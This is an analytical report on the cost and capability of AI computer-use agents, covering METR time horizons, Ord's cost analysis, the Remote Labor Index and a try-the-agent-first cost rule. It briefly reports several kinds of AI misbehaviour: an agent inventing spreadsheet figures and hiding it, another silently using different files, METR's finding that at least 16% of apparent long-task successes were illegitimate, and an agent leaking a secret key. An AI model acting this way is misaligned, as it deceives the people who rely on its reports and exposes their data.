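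Splitting a fixed number of steps among several agents works badly when the total is small, because they may all run out of steps before finishing. But at a combined 200 steps, four agents scored 4.25 points higher than one. It's unclear how far to trust that figure, since ten agents with 50 steps each gained only 2.4 points in the main GPT-5 results.

Some systems choose among possible actions at every step instead of among complete runs. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues object that this can commit the agent to a difficult route when an easier one exists. *On Turn-Level Best-of-N Sampling for Scaling LLM Agents* (2026) argues for choosing at every step, because choosing among finished runs can't change how an agent behaves. In its experiments, choosing each action made coding agents test their work more and repeat failed commands less.

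Small models may not benefit enough to justify the extra tokens. In *Rethinking Inference-Time Scaling in Local Computer-Use Agents*, Lee and Choi (2026) had small open models propose several plans at each step on OSWorld. More plans helped, but a simpler agent with one model and no separate planning stage was more accurate and used far fewer tokens.

### An email can't be sent five times

Best-of-N requires every attempt to start from the same state and not affect the others. That is easy on a benchmark, where the system can run each attempt in its own copy of a virtual machine and then delete the copy. But if five agents try to pay a supplier through a real bank account, the supplier may get five payments, and choosing the best run afterwards doesn't reverse the other four.

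Running each attempt in its own virtual machine doesn't fully isolate it, because the agents may still share an email account, a cloud folder or a shopping cart. Li, Inan and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic World Modeling for Agent Test-time Scaling without Environment Replica*, point out that if one attempt deletes a shared file, the others may fail because it is missing. Copying everything for each attempt is often impractical, because a company's systems can hold millions of records with different access rules.

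One partial solution is to leave the irreversible action until the end. Five agents could each draft an email, and the harness could send only the chosen draft. This wouldn't work for a job that depends on the reply, and it requires every agent to stop before sending anything.

*Computer-Use Agents Gain Little Benefit from a World Model* (2026) describes a system that tries several actions in temporary copies of the machine, looks a few steps ahead in each, and carries out only the best first action on the main machine. This protects the main machine, but an email sent from a copy would still reach its recipient unless the copy were cut off from the outside world.

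Li and colleagues' method simulates several complete attempts without running them, then selects one to carry out. For each proposed action, a model looks up relevant information in the real system through read-only tools, then predicts how the system would respond. It can use Python to compute exact results, such as the text of an edited document.

With GPT-5.4 as the simulator, success on retail customer-service tasks rose from 49.1% with one simulated attempt to 71.9% with four and 77.2% with sixteen. On office tasks involving three applications, it rose only from 25.9% to 34.8%. These gains are promising, but a prediction can be wrong, and many graphical programs have no safe, read-only way to look something up, since even opening a message may mark it as read.

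### Single attempts have caught up

By August 2026, Yutori's copy of the official OSWorld results listed 14 single-attempt results above the 72.6% that Agent S3 had reached with ten attempts. Newer models explain much of this, but better software around the model also helped. HIPPO Agent and VLAA-GUI scored 74.5% and 76.3% in one attempt with Claude Opus 4.5, one of the two models Agent S3 had used for its 72.6%.

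*SCALECUA* (2026) reports that training on automatically generated tasks raised the single-attempt score of a small open model, with 9 billion parameters, from 41.8% to 68.7%. That is close to the 69.9% that GPT-5 needed ten attempts to reach. A one-time training cost can therefore replace the cost of extra attempts on every task.

Stronger agents also have less to gain from retries. When *OfficeQA Pro* (2026) took the most common answer from repeated runs on document questions, the weaker agents improved most. GPT-6 Astra's five runs on a short OSWorld task almost always all succeeded or all failed, so choosing among them could add little.

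Long jobs might leave more room for improvement, because even the best agents fail many of them. But Astra costs $7.39 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0 at high effort, so ten attempts would cost about $74 before judging, compared with about $48 for a person's time. Two or three attempts would be easier to justify if the judge could spot the missing details that make these jobs fail.

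## METR's timed tasks: agent cost beside an expert's wage

Comparing an agent's cost with a person's wage requires knowing how long the work takes a person. METR, an independent evaluator, has measured this for software tasks. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) uses 2,529 hours of timed human attempts to define a model's time horizon, which is how long a person takes on tasks that the model completes 50% of the time.

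### How METR calculates a time horizon

1. Professionals attempt a task while METR times them. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, it counts as a two-hour task. If there is no usable time, an expert or researcher estimates one.
2. The agent attempts the task several times, and each attempt passes or fails.
3. After repeating this for every task, METR fits a logistic curve, which is S-shaped, to the agent's success rate at each task length.
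4. The time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve that METR (2026) uses is equivalent to this formula:

**chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)**

Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and *β* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For example, suppose an agent attempts four tasks eight times each.

| Human time | Successes in eight attempts | Fitted curve |
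|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 7 | 87% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 65% |
| 4 hours | 3 | 35% |
| 16 hours | 1 | 13% |

The best fit has *h* = 2 hours and *β* of about 0.9, so the 50% time horizon is two hours, although none of the four tasks is that long. An 80% chance of success requires much shorter tasks, of at most 2 hours × (1/4)^(1/0.9), or about 26 minutes. For the real models that Kwa and colleagues tested, the 80% horizon was also roughly a fifth of the 50% horizon.

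An agent with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, but it may finish them sooner. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Their success rate can also vary among tasks of similar length. GPT-5, which has a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, always succeeded on about a third of the tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, always failed on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest.

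### Skilled people on unfamiliar projects

Most of the tasks are in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to get a 30-fold speedup from a program that tests trading strategies. HCAST, which supplies most of the tasks longer than a minute, contains only tasks that can be solved by editing text through a command line, so a long time horizon is not evidence that an agent can use a mouse.

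Unlike OSWorld's students, the people METR timed are professionals in these fields, with about five years' experience on average. Most attended a university ranked in the world's top 100. An average computer user couldn't finish most of the longer tasks.

These professionals succeeded in only 286 of 558 recorded attempts (51%) on the longer tasks. So an agent working at its 50% horizon isn't obviously less reliable than a hired expert, although the 51% covers tasks of many lengths. METR leaves out the failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) estimated that accounting for them would raise agents' horizons by 28% to 47%.

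On the other hand, the professionals were new to the projects they worked on, and someone who knows a project can be much faster. When Kwa and colleagues had people fix problems in METR's own software, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it. At that ratio, a task that takes a contractor two hours might take a maintainer 7 to 24 minutes. A firm should therefore compare the agent's cost with 7 to 24 minutes of pay if its own maintainers would otherwise do the job, or with two hours of pay if it would hire a freelancer.

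*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a later version of the same paper, notes that highly skilled people can also finish tasks far faster than average employees. A time horizon in hours therefore depends on which people were timed.

### Horizons and their uncertainty

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Feb 2025 | about 50 minutes (older task set) |
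| GPT-5 | Aug 2025 | 2 hours 17 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Nov 2025 | about 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Feb 2026 | about 12 hours |

Kwa and colleagues estimated that the best horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR later estimated faster growth for the period since 2023, with a doubling every 129 days (95% confidence interval: 104 to 158 days), according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

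The trend is much more certain than any single horizon. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, because there are few very long tasks and many of their human times are guesses. METR expanded the test to 228 tasks in January 2026, but only 31 take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those.

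When METR left out the publicly available tasks, Opus 4.6's horizon fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes, almost entirely because of a handful of machine-learning problems that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and METR suspects the drop only reflects how much a few tasks can affect the result.

The horizon also depends on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR counted every task under 15 minutes as a success, the model's 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change could only improve the model's record. A few failures on very easy tasks had made the logistic curve shallower, which raised its 50% point. Removing those failures made the curve steeper, which also nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to over two hours. Other reasonable curves lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 35%.

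The human times are also noisy. METR estimates that about 80% of individual timed attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. The longest tasks are probably shorter than measured, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. One rough correction would lower the best models' horizons by around 30%, but METR can't rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results from 26 models and found that tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes were all about equally difficult for the models. Going from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. This should make readers cautious about comparing short horizons with long ones.

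Metavert reports that METR reviewed runs on tasks over eight hours and judged at least 16% of the apparent successes illegitimate. METR says it checks for such cheating before it publishes a horizon, but any undetected cases would inflate the longest horizons.

### The newest models

In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. As of September, it still listed Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 without a time horizon.

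METR doesn't have enough hard tasks to find the limits of recent models. In June 2026, it ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on what the model could do. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that none of the public models METR had tested had solved, though it occasionally misread subtle instructions. For Mythos 5.2, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic and on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model. METR judged Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers.

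METR updated its tests on 20 November, in a post whose full title describes capabilities as also "getting harder to measure" (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some of the new tasks would take people far longer than the old ones, and others are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models were weaker where the work needed judgment. For example, when METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the designs useful.

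That weakness matters when estimating wage savings from a time horizon. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) puts the 80% horizons extrapolated from METR's results at 33 times the one OpenAI reports for its internal work and 41 times Google's. The comparison is rough, because it converts models' general capability scores into METR horizons instead of using measured ones, and the companies may define a successful task differently. But it is consistent with METR's own finding that agents do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the whole result instead of running automatic tests.

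### What more spending bought

METR's page for GPT-5 charts how an agent's time horizon grows as the agent spends more on tokens. The philosopher Toby Ord analysed the chart in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (December 2025). The chart also has a line for people, which is nearly straight because an eight-hour task costs about eight times as much in wages as a one-hour task. Ord puts the human rate at $120 an hour at best.

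The agents' lines rise steeply and then flatten, until extra money hardly lengthens the horizon. Some lines jump at the very end because certain models did not submit their answers until then. METR originally published the chart to show that it might have stopped GPT-5 before its performance levelled off.

METR's total spending on a test is a poor guide to what a user would pay. METR wants to know the best each model can do, so it keeps spending until performance stops improving, and sometimes well beyond that. A user could stop much earlier and get nearly the same result. The chart also includes only the cost of tokens, not the time people spend writing instructions, checking the work and fixing mistakes.

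### Ord's hourly cost

Ord asked whether agents become less competitive with people as their horizons grow. If the best horizon and the cost of reaching it both triple in a year, agents cost the same per hour of human work as before. If the cost grows faster than the horizon, the record-setting agents get more expensive relative to people.

To measure this, Ord defines an agent's hourly cost as follows:

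**hourly cost = cost of a task at the agent's 50% time horizon ÷ length of that horizon**

The hourly cost is the agent's cost divided by the hours a person needs for the task. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that takes people two hours, its hourly cost is $10, even if it finishes in 15 minutes.

An agent's hourly cost varies with its budget because its horizon depends on how much it may spend. Ord calls the budget with the lowest hourly cost the sweet spot. Beyond it, a 1% increase in spending lengthens the horizon by less than 1%. He also marks a saturation point, where lengthening the horizon by 1% requires 10% more spending.

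| Agent | Point on the chart | Cost per human hour |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | sweet spot | $0.40 |
| Grok 4 | start of the final plateau | $13 |
| GPT-5 | tasks of about 45 minutes | $13 |
| GPT-5 | tasks of 2 hours | $120 |
| o3 | sweet spot | $40 |
| o3 | full horizon of 1.5 hours | $350 |

At these rates, GPT-5 costs about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour task, so a horizon 2.7 times as long costs about 25 times as much. On the two-hour task, the agent costs as much as the engineer and fails half the time.

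Agents on the chart with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, at both their sweet spots and their saturation points. Ord calls this moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. He concludes that practical use of agents will fall further and further behind METR's trend, because the longest horizons will be too expensive when models first reach them.

### Are the costs really that high?

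Ord himself doubts some of the figures. METR apparently estimated the token costs of o3 and GPT-5 from those of o1, an earlier OpenAI model, and he thinks the real costs could be several times lower. If they were a fifth as high, GPT-5 would cost $24 an hour on two-hour tasks instead of $120. Lower costs would also weaken the trend, because these two models are among the most expensive on the chart and have some of the longest horizons. A second METR chart, which uses tokens instead of dollars, shows a smaller gap between OpenAI's reasoning models and the others, though models with longer horizons still tend to use more tokens.

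A more serious objection is that Ord divides the wrong cost by the horizon. METR's chart shows the spending limit an agent needs to reach a given horizon, which can be far more than it spends on a typical task of that length. Suppose an agent spends $4 on each two-hour task it solves and $40 on each eight-hour task. Its successes on eight-hour tasks help raise the fitted curve, so it may need a $40 limit to reach a two-hour horizon. Ord's method would then give $40 ÷ 2, or $20 per hour of task length, although the agent never spends more than $5 per hour on a task it solves.

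Some critics have priced METR's recorded runs one at a time. They estimate that successful runs near a model's horizon cost a few percent of what a person would, with no upward trend from older models to newer ones. This method probably understates what agents cost, because they tend to succeed on tasks that are cheap for them, and users also pay for the failures. But if failed runs cost as much as successful ones, a 50% success rate would only double the cost per success, and the agent would still be far cheaper than the expert. The critics seem to be right about the typical cost, but Ord's analysis remains useful for deciding whether to raise an agent's spending limit, because the last part of the horizon is expensive to reach.

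Falling prices also limit his conclusion. Suppose a new model costs three times as much as an engineer at its full horizon, and the price of that level of performance halves every six months. That performance would cost the same as the engineer in just under ten months. High costs at the frontier would then delay the use of agents but not prevent it. The delay would keep growing, as Ord expects, only if each new model started at a higher multiple of the human wage than the last.

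Later models don't seem to fit that pattern. Claude Opus 4.8 cost $72.40 per attempt on OSWorld 2.0 in June 2026, or about $45 per hour of human work, based on the median human time of about 1.6 hours. In September, GPT-6 Astra at high effort cost $7.39 per attempt, or less than $5 per hour of human work, and earned a higher partial score. The two tests used different harnesses and somewhat different jobs. These also aren't costs at a 50% horizon, because Opus finished fewer than half the jobs in June and Astra isn't known to have finished half in September. Still, a tenfold drop with better results is hard to reconcile with steadily rising hourly costs.

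Ord's measure also treats a two-hour task as worth twice as much as a one-hour task. The longer task may be worth more than that, because a manager who can hand over a whole job doesn't have to divide it up and check each part. A buyer might then reasonably accept a higher hourly cost for longer tasks, provided the agent succeeds often enough to break even.

### Computer use in 2025 and since

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the same method to other kinds of work. As of March 2025, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes on science questions, contest mathematics and software. Their horizons on computer use were about 50 times shorter, or roughly one to four minutes.

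METR suggested that poor tools might explain the short horizons, since misplaced clicks were so common among the failures on the original OSWorld. But horizons were also very short on WebArena, where agents could read the structure of a web page instead of a screenshot, so misplaced clicks were probably only part of the explanation.

The figure of one to four minutes is now well out of date. Single models have passed 85% on OSWorld, where half the tasks took the students less than two minutes, so its tasks are too short to show the task length at which these models succeed half the time. The longer jobs in OSWorld 2.0 give at least a rough idea of that horizon.

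Counting only fully completed jobs, agents' horizons in mid-2026 were still much shorter on desktop work than on software tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 finished only a fifth of the desktop jobs that take a person less than 45 minutes, so its horizon on desktop work was probably under 45 minutes. Its predecessor, Opus 4.6, had a horizon of about 12 hours on METR's software tasks, at least 16 times as long. By September, Claude Fable 5.1 was finishing 42% of the OSWorld 2.0 jobs, which would put its desktop horizon very roughly at an hour or more.

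## The Remote Labor Index and matched studies: agents beside paid workers

METR timed people on tasks chosen to test AI, whereas the Remote Labor Index uses freelance projects that professionals had already finished, with records of their hours and the price of each project. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI released the index in October 2025, when the best agent did acceptable work on 2.5% of the projects. By November 2026, the best result had risen to 41.3%.

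### Real projects and their prices

For *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) hired freelancers through Upwork, an online marketplace, and bought samples of their past work for an average of $41 each. A smaller number of projects came from elsewhere online. After filtering, 240 projects remained, in fields such as architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. Each includes a written brief, the input files and the professional's finished work.

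The professionals reported spending an average of 28.9 hours on a project and charging $632.60. The medians are much lower, at 11.5 hours and $200, because a few projects are very large. Dividing the average price by the average time gives about $22 an hour. Many of the professionals probably earn less, since the recruited freelancers had made an average of $23,364 on Upwork over 2,341 hours, or about $10 an hour. An agent therefore competes with fairly cheap labour here, although some of the prices are several years old and Mazeika and colleagues didn't adjust them for inflation.

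The agent receives the brief and the input files. Three people independently compare its work with the professional's. The work passes if a majority judge that a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and that it satisfies the brief at least as well as the professional's version. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Mazeika and colleagues first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could meet every item and still look unprofessional.

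The judges agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it sounds, because when nearly all the work is bad, judges agree mostly by rejecting it. Two people who each accepted a random 3% of the projects would also agree about 94% of the time. More reassuringly, Mazeika and colleagues rechecked every success for mistakes. They expect agreement to fall as agents' work becomes more complex.

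The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, so even a perfect score wouldn't mean that agents could do everything a remote worker does.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reported the next large jump in July 2026. The November figures below are from Anthropic's launch table for Claude Fable 5.2.

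| Published | Agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| Oct 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| before Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, in Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| Jul 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Jul 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Nov 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
| Nov 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2, high effort | 41.3% |

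(Clark (2026), in *Import AI 464*, gives 16.1% for Fable 5, a difference of less than one project.)

Some of the rise up to July came from better test conditions. The Center for AI Safety ran the July models in Claude Code and Codex, the companies' own coding harnesses, and added a tool for using the screen. Each agent had a Linux desktop with more than 30 professional programs, a powerful graphics processor when it needed one, and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent acted as a demanding client and sent the work back until it was satisfied or the budget ran out. The older models might also have done better under these conditions, so the table doesn't show how much of the rise came from the models themselves.

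Fable 5.2's result corresponds to 99 of the 240 projects, with a margin of error of about six percentage points. Opus 5.5 passed 51, and the gap between the two is far too large to be due to chance. Opus 5.5 passed only one more project than Astra.

A score like this depends heavily on who judged the work. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge and tuned it to match people's verdicts on older models, but it accepted far too many projects from newer ones. It accepted 18.8% of Opus 4.8's projects, compared with 8.3% for human judges, and 17.9% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 6.3%. If Fable 5.2 was graded by an AI judge with a similar error, its true rate might be only 14% to 18%.

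The jump to 41.3% looks real. A lenient AI judge would probably have given Fable 5.1 much more than the 17.9% in Anthropic's table, which is only slightly above the 15.8% that human judges gave the model's predecessor. The table leaves the method to a separate system card. A human-judged result from the Center for AI Safety would settle the question.

### Failing the project without failing at the computer

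In one architecture project, the worker has to use a scanned plan, photographs and measurements to produce a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture, but made it with an image generator. The picture was supposed to be rendered from a 3D model, and the model GPT-5.5 delivered was crude and misshapen. An AI judge would have to open the model in the right program to notice.

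Such a project requires an agent to operate the software and also to know what makes a bathroom practical and what a client would consider finished. Most office workers would fail nearly all the architecture and animation projects, however well they can use a computer. So an agent could score 5% on this index and still operate a computer as well as an average person.

In the first round, judges found poor quality in 45.6% of the work and missing parts in 35.7%, such as a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes. Corrupted or empty files, which look more like trouble with the computer, affected 17.6%. Some work had several faults. The agents did best at editing audio, generating images, writing reports and coding interactive charts, where they could often avoid complicated graphical programs.

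Giving the agent a screen didn't obviously help. In the first round, GPT-5 passed 1.7% of projects from the command line and 0.8% in a computer-use harness, though the difference was only two projects.

### The agent's bill and the freelancer's fee

The Center for AI Safety has published the spending limits for the July runs but not what the runs cost. The limit was $50 per project for most models and $150 for Fable 5, and the Center chose limits that few projects would reach.

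Under these limits, each accepted project would have cost at most $600 with Opus 4.8 and about $950 with Fable 5, compared with an average freelancer's fee of $633. Actual spending was lower, perhaps much lower, so the July agents may have been cheaper than freelancers per accepted project, even counting failed attempts. But someone would still have had to review the results to find the one in every six or twelve that was good.

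The average fee also overstates the value of the work agents complete if they mostly succeed on small projects. Manus passed 2.5% of the projects in 2025, but those projects accounted for only 1.2% of total fees.

### Forty-eight workers and four agents

Wang, Shao and colleagues (2025), in *How Do AI Agents Do Human Work?*, compared people and agents more directly by giving them the same 16 tasks and recording how they worked. The tasks covered data analysis, engineering, computation, writing and design, and included checking attendance records and designing a company's web page. Three freelancers with relevant experience did each task, 48 in all, using whatever software they liked. The four agents were ChatGPT Agent, Manus, and the open-source OpenHands harness with either GPT-4o or Claude Sonnet 4.

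The agents were much faster and cheaper. On tasks that both completed successfully, they took 88.3% less time than the people. The freelancers charged an average of $24.79 per task, while OpenHands cost $0.94 with GPT-4o and $2.39 with Claude. These are costs per attempt, however, and the agents' success rates were 32.5% to 49.5% lower than the people's.

Some of the failures would be hard for a client to spot. In one task, the agent had to copy figures from pictures of bills into a spreadsheet. It couldn't read the bills, so it made up plausible numbers and delivered the spreadsheet without saying so. Another agent had trouble reading its company reports, so it searched the web and used different files. The freelancers often did more than the instructions required. Two thirds of those who designed the web page also made it work on phones and tablets, while every agent designed only for a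 laptop.

People and agents went through broadly the same stages, but the agents wrote code in 93.8% of cases. They did so even for slides and logos, which most of the people made by eye in a graphical interface. This helps explain why the agents were so fast and why their documents often looked plain. It also means that the study compares how agents and workers do a job more than how well they use a mouse.

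These agents are old by late-2026 standards. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 43.9% on OSWorld, about half of what the best single models later reached, so the quality gap has probably narrowed. The preference for code seems to have persisted, since GPT-5.5 was still editing files directly in the OSWorld 2.0 tests of June 2026.

### When it pays to try the agent first

A low price per attempt can mislead a buyer who also has to pay for failures. Mazeika and colleagues' measure of savings, autoflation, leaves out failed attempts because it counts only the cheapest acceptable version of each project, whether a person or an agent made it. Suppose a freelancer charges $200 for each of two projects, and an agent that costs $50 per attempt can do only one of them. Autoflation counts $50 for one project and $200 for the other, a saving of 37.5%. A buyer who doesn't know which project the agent can do pays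 for two attempts, has to work out which one failed, and then pays the freelancer $200 for that project, saving 25%.

A simple rule includes these costs. Let *c* be the agent's cost for one attempt, *r* the cost of reviewing the result, *p* the chance that the result is acceptable, and *h* the cost of having a person do the task. The buyer always pays for the attempt and the review, and pays the person only if the attempt fails:

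**expected cost of trying the agent first = *c* + *r* + (1 − *p*)*h***

This is less than *h* only if:

***c* + *r* < *ph***

For now, we assume that the reviewer is always right, that a failed attempt produces nothing useful but does no harm, and that the person then starts from scratch.

The median task in OSWorld 2.0 takes a person 1.6 hours. If we assume a wage of $30 an hour, plus 40% for benefits, payroll taxes and other overheads, a person costs $42 an hour, or $67.20 for the task.

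Claude Opus 4.8, the best agent in the June 2026 tests, cost $72.40 per attempt and strictly completed 20.6% of the jobs in *OSWorld 2.0*. Even if it never failed, it would cost more than the person. Trying the agent first and paying the person when it failed would cost $125.76 per job on average before any review, nearly twice as much as using the person alone. This approach would break even only if the person cost about $220 an hour and the review were free.

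GPT-6 Astra cost $7.39 per attempt in cua-speedrun at high reasoning effort. To apply the rule, we need Astra's strict completion rate, but the results of Aggarwal and colleagues show only that the rate was at least 25%. It can't be above Astra's partial score of 75%, because each completed job counts in full towards that score.

Results from two other agents suggest that the true rate is in the lower half of this range. Simular's Sai, whose partial score on Steel.dev is just below Astra's, had a strict completion rate of 28.3%. Claude Fable 5.1, whose partial score is just above Astra's, had a rate of 41.7%. The midpoint, 35%, is a reasonable guess for Astra, although the three tests used different settings.

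The table shows the expected cost of trying Astra first, compared with $67.20 for the person alone. It assumes that the reviewer also costs $42 an hour and that Astra's 52 jobs would take a person as long per job as the full set.

| Review time | 25% strict (minimum) | 35% strict (guess) | 75% strict (maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | $57.79 | $51.07 | $24.19 |
| 10 minutes | $64.79 | $58.07 | $31.19 |
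| 30 minutes | $78.79 | $72.07 | $45.19 |
| 60 minutes | $99.79 | $93.07 | $66.19 |

At a 35% success rate, trying Astra first saves money only if the review takes less than 23 minutes. At 25%, the limit is 13 minutes. Astra's price is no longer the main obstacle, since making it free would add only about ten minutes to either limit.

If the reviewer and the worker cost the same per hour, the agent is worth trying only when the review takes a smaller share of the job's time than *p* − *c*/*h*. For Astra at 35%, that limit is 24%. The limit approaches *p* as agents get cheaper, so even a free agent that succeeds a third of the time is worth trying only on work that someone can check in less than a third of the time it takes to do.

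Short tasks leave little time for checking the agent's work. Astra at low effort fully completed 87.2% of cua-speedrun's OSWorld tasks for 53 cents each. The students' median time of 112 seconds would cost $1.31 at $42 an hour, which leaves about 52 seconds to review the agent's result before the saving disappears. That time must also cover writing the instruction, unless a person doing the task would have needed the same one.

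Large projects are more promising for agents. The Center for AI Safety found that agents were no less likely to succeed on Remote Labor Index projects that took people longer. Agents failed at some jobs that are quick for a professional, such as transcribing music, but finished in minutes some work that takes people hours. If an agent is as likely to succeed on a $2,000 project as on a $200 one, and its cost grows more slowly than the fee, it is better to try it on the larger project. If Fable 5.2 cost $150 per attempt, its 41.3% success rate would make it worth trying on any project with a fee above about $360, excluding review costs. That is more than the median project in the index costs but well below the average.

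A buyer can also apply the rule to each kind of work separately, instead of using the average success rate. A buyer who knows that an agent usually succeeds at audio editing and fails at floor plans can give it only the audio editing.

### What a review costs and what it misses

The judges of the Remote Labor Index took an average of 11.4 minutes to review each project, although the projects took professionals days to complete. A real client would probably need longer, because the judges could compare the agent's work with a professional's finished version, which a client wouldn't have. The judges were also mostly rejecting bad work, and finding one obvious fault is faster than checking that there are none.

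In the study by Wang and colleagues, freelancers who used AI for particular steps worked 24.3% faster than those who used none, but those who handed it the whole task were 17.7% slower, partly because they spent so long checking and debugging its output. The evidence for the slowdown is weak. Only about a quarter of the work involved AI, and freelancers handed over the whole task in only a quarter of those cases, so the figure probably reflects about three people. They may also have been less skilled to begin with.

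Handing an agent part of a job can work better than handing over all of it. Manus failed one data-analysis task because it couldn't navigate to the right files. When a person collected the files first, the agent did the analysis correctly, and the task took 68.7% less time than when the person worked alone.

A failed attempt can also leave work that the person can use. If each of Astra's failed attempts saved the person a third of the work, trying Astra first with a 30-minute review would cost $57.51 instead of $72.07, and would be worthwhile. Astra's partial score suggests that its failed attempts often contain much of the work. But repairing a spreadsheet with invented figures could take longer than starting again.

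Errors that the reviewer misses can matter more than any of this. Let *d* be the share of bad results that the reviewer catches, and *L* the total loss from accepting a bad one, including the cost of putting it right later:

**expected cost = *c* + *r* + (1 − *p*) × (*d* × *h* + (1 − *d*) × *L*)**

Suppose Astra succeeds 35% of the time, and a 10-minute review catches 80% of its bad results. Then 13% of jobs contain an error that nobody notices. Trying the agent first costs $49.33 plus 13% of *L*, the cost of a missed error, so it stops being worthwhile once *L* exceeds about $137. At $500 per missed error, the expected cost is $114, compared with $67.20 for the person. A wrong figure in an internal draft might cost almost nothing, but one in a tax return could easily cost more than $500.

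This comparison assumes that people make no mistakes, which is unfair to the agent. If 5% of the person's jobs also contained an unnoticed error, the limit would rise from $137 to about $169. The students failed more than a quarter of the much shorter OSWorld tasks, so the human error rate could be well above 5% for some kinds of work.

Some damage happens before anyone reviews the work. In the OSWorld 2.0 tests, one agent published a secret key while uploading a project, and rejecting the finished job wouldn't make the key secret again. If one attempt in a hundred did $1,000 of damage, it would add $10 to the average cost of an attempt, more than the $9 that Astra saves in the table at 35% success with a 10-minute review. Limiting what the agent can access, or requiring approval before it sends or publishes anything, would reduce this risk but also save less time.
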